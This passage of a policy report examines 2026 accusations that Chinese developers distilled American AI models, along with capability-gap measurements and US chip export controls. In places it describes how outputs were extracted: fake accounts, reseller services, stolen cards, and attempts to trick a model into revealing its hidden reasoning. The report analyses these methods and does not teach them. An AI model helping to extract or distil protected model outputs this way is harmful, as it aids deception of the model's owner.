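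According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved users' sessions with its own models and replayed them to Claude to generate training material, without showing Claude's answers to the users. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges from data vendors. MiniMax set up a company, with no visible link to itself, that resold access to American models. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect customers' exchanges with those models, since the service offered no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's.

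The forwarded requests contained sensitive material. Anthropic thinks that one Kimi user, who was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of one person from cameras in Chengdu. Requests to DeepSeek included working passwords for a Russian government database. If the Chinese government had been closely directing these campaigns, it would hardly have wanted such data to reach an American company. This suggests that the companies acted on their own, or at least that nobody in Beijing had examined what they were doing.

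Anthropic's report does not clearly support the claim about K3. It says that Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus models. The only attempt to copy Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking interfered. Anthropic presented selected cases, so it may have left out an attempt by Moonshot to copy Fable. But Anthropic owns the model that Moonshot allegedly copied, so its report would have been a natural place to confirm the accusation.

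### The agencies' advisory of 8 September

Three US agencies made the most official accusations on 8 September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says they have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024. It also repeats the claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3.

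The advisory lists the American models that each company used, but some of the dates it gives conflict with the models' release dates. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek first released R1 and V3 by January 2025, and both American models came out after July 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the two American models still came out after the period given in the advisory.

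Moonshot's list includes one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname. It also includes GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone train on its output. These errors are a reason not to treat every entry as verified, but they do not disprove the main accusation.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone is a poor guide to how much distillation helped. To show that it is the core, the agencies would need to know how well the Chinese models would perform without it.

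They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data. DeepSeek's technical report had said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. It misled people mainly because they took it for the whole cost of building the model.

The advisory says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the advisory gives no direct evidence of state direction or coordination.

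The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee went further in their November report, which examined Airbnb and DoorDash. They found that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data. The committees drew on the September advisory, consulted frontier AI developers and received classified briefings. Their finding is therefore not independent of the earlier accusations, though the classified material may include evidence the public has not seen.

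The same overlap affects the advisory. It refers to companies' disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts, and its description of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours matches Anthropic's from February. On some points, the claims made by Anthropic, the agencies and Congress probably come from a single source.

### What company logs cannot show

A log records a customer's questions and the model's responses, but it cannot show whether the customer then trained a model on the responses, tested its own model against them, discarded them or simply read them.

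Anthropic sometimes has better evidence. It says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. If so, SenseTime's requests to Claude would describe the training. Anthropic also says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows. It may have learned this from Alibaba's use of Claude to build training systems.

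Proof that a Chinese developer trained a model on Claude's answers would not show how much the answers helped. Measuring this would require two copies of the same model, one trained with the answers and one without, and only the developer could make that comparison exactly. Anthropic says, without giving scores, that distillation brought significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Published experiments suggest that such gains are possible, but their size varies a great deal with the student model and the quality of the examples.

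Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid progress of these Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but its counts cannot establish this. The company also used the claim to support chip export controls, which it had long favored, arguing that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips. Its interest in the conclusion is a good reason to want an outside auditor to see the logs, though it does not make them false.

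### The replies

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander" and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Not responding isn't an admission, but the embassy's general denials don't address the claims about particular accounts and employees.

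China also says that American firms distil Chinese models. The reported case is Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. If true, copying goes in both directions, though not necessarily in breach of any terms. DeepSeek, for example, published R1 under a licence that explicitly allows distillation, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

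American companies have broken such rules among themselves. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted in court, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's output. This suggests that unauthorised distillation is not unique to Chinese developers, though it does not show that American companies have done it on the scale alleged here.

Critics often object that the accusers built their own models from other people's work without permission. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. The objection doesn't affect whether the Chinese companies did what Anthropic says, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that learning from somebody else's text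 is itself theft.

### Whether unauthorised distillation is theft

The simplest legal complaint is breach of contract. Anthropic's post refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions, although Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating "corporate law". A company agrees to those terms when it opens an account, but one that buys access or transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to them, and Anthropic might have to sue the reseller instead. Even if Anthropic clearly won, the judgment could be hard to enforce in China.

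Courts may also refuse to let a company control the use of text through its terms of service alone. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim by the social network X against a firm that copied public posts, partly because X was trying to create rights that copyright law does not give it. The case is only a rough guide because Claude's answers are not public posts.

Copyright is a weak basis for a complaint. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, which leaves much of what a model writes on its own without copyright. Anthropic and OpenAI also give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. A developer accused of infringing could argue fair use, the defence Anthropic itself used in a case over books. The judge in that case ruled that training on lawfully bought copies was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated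 ones was not.

Trade-secret law is more promising for the American companies, because federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to learn a secret, and fake accounts involve misrepresentation. But the law protects only secret information, and an answer sent to a paying customer usually isn't secret. The law also does not treat reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it, as improper.

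Claude's full reasoning is the best candidate for a trade secret, because Anthropic hides it from customers and shows them a summary. If a company tricked Claude into revealing that reasoning, Anthropic could argue that it had taken reasonable steps to protect it. A federal appeals court accepted a related argument in 2020, in a dispute between two sellers of insurance software. Anyone could look up a single price on one firm's website, but the court held that using a program to take millions of prices could amount to taking the secret database behind them. American courts have not settled whether the same argument applies to an AI model's answers.

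Anthropic says that resellers use stolen credit cards and access keys, which would be criminal whatever the legal status of the models' answers. The victim of card theft is the cardholder, though, and a Chinese developer would share the guilt only if it took part in the theft or knew about it.

People who object to the word "theft" point out that the owner still has its model and that the copier may have paid for every answer. Those who use the word reply that the copier uses deception to benefit from expensive research. US officials do not treat all distillation as theft. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms whose covert distillation campaigns "cross the line into IP theft", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The government can impose sanctions without a court ruling on what counts as theft.

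## How large the gap is and what happened when access was cut

If Chinese developers depend on American models and chips, the gap between the two countries should widen when the United States cuts off either one. Testing this requires a measure of the gap, and several organisations publish one. Most of their figures for 2026 fall between three and nine months.

### Measuring a lead in months

Evaluators usually report the gap as a lag, meaning the time since a leading model first scored as well as the newest follower on the same tests. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) measures this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months.

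The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those models came out more than eight months apart, so a follower that is four months behind may need much longer than four months to catch up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind. It scored 51 points when the best closed model had already reached 60.

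The lag is also smallest on the day a new model appears. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months. If one is four months behind at release, the lag grows to ten months just before the next one, unless another Chinese company releases a better model first. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

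The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the two countries directly. In April CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its method treats models like students sitting an exam:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates both from the test results and reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800, similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

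Epoch and CAISI disagree less than their figures suggest. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But Epoch's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, K2.6 would be weaker than GPT-5, released eight months before it, and at the high end it would be stronger than GPT-5.4 Pro, released the month before it.

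The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models had been six to ten months behind the frontier for most of 2025.

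The gap in hacking ability may have widened again by October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, though the two organisations use different tests.

| Measurement | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
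| CAISI, five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 months |

Percentages are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on which tests an evaluator includes. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. But in CAISI's evaluation, V4 was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and 34 points behind on a programming test.

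### Open models and Chinese models

Epoch and UK AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese but closed, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is American but open-weight. The two comparisons give similar results for now because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American.

If Beijing stopped companies from publishing weights, open models would fall further behind even though Chinese developers would be just as capable as before. The open models' lag would shrink if an American company published the weights of a very strong model, even without any progress in China.

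Neither comparison covers unreleased models. OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra and then shelved it, so the American lead may be longer than released models suggest. A Chinese company could also be keeping its best model private.

### Why test scores can flatter a copied model

V4 was about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, and eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included two that it kept out of developers' training data as far as possible. On one of those two, which involves rewriting programs in a different language, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. But V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests.

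Distillation could cause this pattern. A company that collects answers to mathematics and programming questions gets a model that is good at such questions, and public tests contain many of them. But customers also bring long tasks and unusual problems that the company collected no examples of. Gudibande and colleagues found that copying one narrow skill is much easier than matching a model broadly.

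But any developer, including an American one, can produce the same pattern without copying anyone, by practising on questions that resemble the tests or by reporting only its best results. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside services that can make them perform worse.

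*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes hacking tests that the British and American institutes jointly ran on K3 in July. One test used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent and K3 scored 32.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. American companies block many hacking requests, so a company copying their models would struggle to collect good answers on this subject. GLM-5.2 lagged by only four months on UK AISI's short tasks, which fits this explanation less well.

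Chinese models have become much more useful for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

### How much compute each side has

Kahl estimates that American firms have about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese firms. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), a blog post by a data-centre contractor, cites an estimate that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 390,000 Nvidia H200 chips in 2026. The United States has permitted exports of up to 850,000 H200s, which would have roughly tripled that supply, but Chinese companies have ordered few of them.

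Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. If both estimates are right, Moonshot used less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI did.

### How China could stay close with fewer chips

Copying is one explanation, and the most persuasive evidence for it is how developers respond when they lose access. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes an unnamed source who says that Moonshot found it harder to collect data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and turned to Google's and Meta's. This suggests that Moonshot needed the data, though the company has said that K3's gains came from changes to the model's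 architecture.

Published research is free and legal to use. Google researchers published the basic design of today's language models in 2017, and DeepSeek explained how it trained R1. A product can also show competitors that a method works even if its maker explains nothing, as OpenAI's o1 did. This helps explain why so many developers can follow the leaders, but not why a few stay much closer than the rest, since all can read the same papers.

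Hiring can spread unpublished knowledge. Moonshot's founder, for example, used to work at Google and Meta, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. But what an engineer learned at an American company goes out of date quickly, so hiring can keep the gap small only if people keep moving.

Efficient engineering could explain K2.5's low training compute. CAISI also found V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests. Zhipu claims that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size. But efficiency is hard to separate from copying, because training on a stronger model's answers also saves compute.

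Chinese companies may also have had access to more good chips than the export rules suggest. DeepSeek's technical report says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a weakened chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. In the summer of 2025, Mint reported that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China since April. Moonshot rents much of its compute abroad, and Reuters' source says the capacity available in China could not replace it.

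Several of these explanations are probably true, and they depend on each other. Answers from a rival's model are most useful to a developer that already has a good base model, and building one takes chips and skilled engineers. Losing the answers, the chips or the engineers might widen the gap a lot, so it makes little sense to say that copying accounts for a fixed share of China's progress.

### Chip controls since 2022

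On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced export controls on advanced chips and computers that contain them. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarises these controls. Chinese companies have since stayed within about a year of the frontier, and their models moved closer to it in hacking ability between 2025 and mid-2026. Without the controls they might have caught up completely, so their progress does not show that the controls failed.

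The controls also kept changing. In 2025 the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, and then allowed them again. In January 2026 it began reviewing exports of the more powerful H200 case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

In 2025 the shortage limited how many people could use Chinese models more than it limited the quality of the models. Mint describes slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections, and Moonshot admitted that Kimi K2 was painfully slow. None of the measurements of the gap would show this, because they test a model's answers rather than how many customers a company can serve.

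Shortages have also delayed training. DeepSeek postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). American companies had not yet introduced their strongest defences against distillation, so this delay is better evidence about chips than anything from late 2026. But the controls were not the only cause, since Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's products.

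### Cutting off the models

In June 2026 foreign nationals lost access to Anthropic's strongest models. The suspension was too short to be a useful test of cutting access, because Anthropic released Fable 5 again on 1 July. Chinese developers already lacked authorised access, and Anthropic says Moonshot relied mostly on the older Opus models. K3 appeared about two weeks after the re-release, too soon for the suspension to have had much visible effect on it.

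The measures of autumn 2026 went further. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and that American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning. DeepSeek is reportedly also struggling with these obstacles. If Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models, one company's defences mostly push copiers towards another's models. Such defences would work better if all the leading developers adopted them, although a copier could still use open-weight models.

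### The rule on overseas data centres

The Commerce Department's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out its main parts:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.
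- Data centres that operate as a single pool count together, so an owner cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings.
- Suppliers need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some American-linked companies and approved buyers.
- Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt if the parties file a report.

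The rule can also apply to chips already in place. If a foreign data centre starts to provide the restricted access, its owner must get permission, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS will review applications case by case rather than ban the trade outright, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, that many H100s would take about seven and a half months to train Kimi K2.5 and about seven years to train GPT-5, based on Epoch's estimates of the computation each model required. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several data centres. That would be enough to serve customers or produce training data, but a frontier training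 run needs thousands of chips that work closely together.

According to Reuters, Nvidia quickly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Moonshot has looked for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chip-makers about using their processors for training.

### Whether Zhipu and Moonshot have delayed their models

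In late November, several outlets reported that the new restrictions had delayed Chinese models. The original Reuters report relies on unnamed people and describes two different situations.

Zhipu did not release GLM-5.5 in November as planned, two people confirmed to Reuters. One of them said better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, and that the chip rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware cites Reuters but attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, which reverses the order of the two causes.

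Moonshot expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas compute, according to one person cited in a report. Kimi K4 would then appear around the middle of 2027 instead of in about January. Moonshot has not missed a release date, but the same report says that safeguards against distillation have already slowed the company down.

The chip rule is very unlikely to have caused Zhipu's first delay, because it took effect in the month when GLM-5.5 was due. Companies that were already providing computing services also have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get licences. However, pressure on chips began before the rule. On 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, and some suppliers may have withdrawn early. Zhipu could also have run into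 ordinary technical trouble, because GLM-5.5 is about four times as large as the model behind GLM-5.4.

### Why nobody can yet separate the two causes

Limits on chips and distillation hit many of the same companies within about two months, and each makes the other worse. A developer that cannot copy another model's written reasoning can produce its own through reinforcement learning, but that takes more compute, which is also becoming scarcer. If Zhipu finishes GLM-5.5 late, the delay alone will not show how long the model would have taken under only one of the restrictions.

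In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow from three to six months to about nine months. But American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the gap on the index could have grown even if no Chinese company had slowed down.

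Comparing DeepSeek with Moonshot could help identify the cause of a slowdown. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, while Moonshot rents computing power abroad, so the rule on overseas data centres should hurt DeepSeek less. If DeepSeek slows down just as much, the defences against distillation become the more likely cause. The comparison would be rough, because Huawei's chips have their own problems.

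The abilities that suffer most may also help show whether a slowdown comes from losing access to a rival's answers or from a shortage of chips. Losing the answers should do less harm in mathematics, where automatic checks can replace them, than in writing and advice. A shortage of chips should slow progress in all three. Models released in the next few months may also help separate the two causes, because those that appear before mid-February will reflect the defences against distillation more than the new chip rule.

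### Whether controls make China self-sufficient

Many critics expect the controls to backfire. The Hindustan Times opinion article *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025) argues that they push Chinese companies to develop their own chips and then sell them abroad. Its main example is Zhipu, which released a competitive model about six months after the Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist in January 2025. But that model ran on eight Nvidia H20s, so it is better evidence of gaps in the controls than of Chinese independence from American chips.

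DeepSeek is a stronger example because it reportedly trained V4 on Huawei's chips within a year of failing with them. The small orders for H200s also fit the objection.

Beijing's 2015 industrial plan already aimed to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones, seven years before the first AI controls. The controls probably sped up this effort by giving Chinese chip-makers customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best products.

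Controls could slow China down for several years but leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 might accept that tradeoff. The delay is worth much less to someone who expects AGI in the 2040s, and the stronger Chinese industry could last for decades.

### Measures still pending

Congress is considering H.R. 8283, a House bill on the copying of American models, and chip provisions in the annual defence bill. BIS can loosen its own rules whenever the administration changes its mind, as it did with the H200, but it could not repeal a law. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that the House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill overlaps with much of the November rule and would give controls on rented chips a firmer legal basis.

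Officials have discussed sanctions for unauthorised distillation but have not imposed any. Zhipu's progress since 2025 suggests that a trade blacklist alone would not stop a developer. Financial sanctions could do more harm to a company that sells to foreign customers or raises money abroad, but the company would keep the answers it has already collected.

China can retaliate by withholding materials that American industry needs. The Straits Times reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. China had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. Gallium and germanium are used in some kinds of chips.
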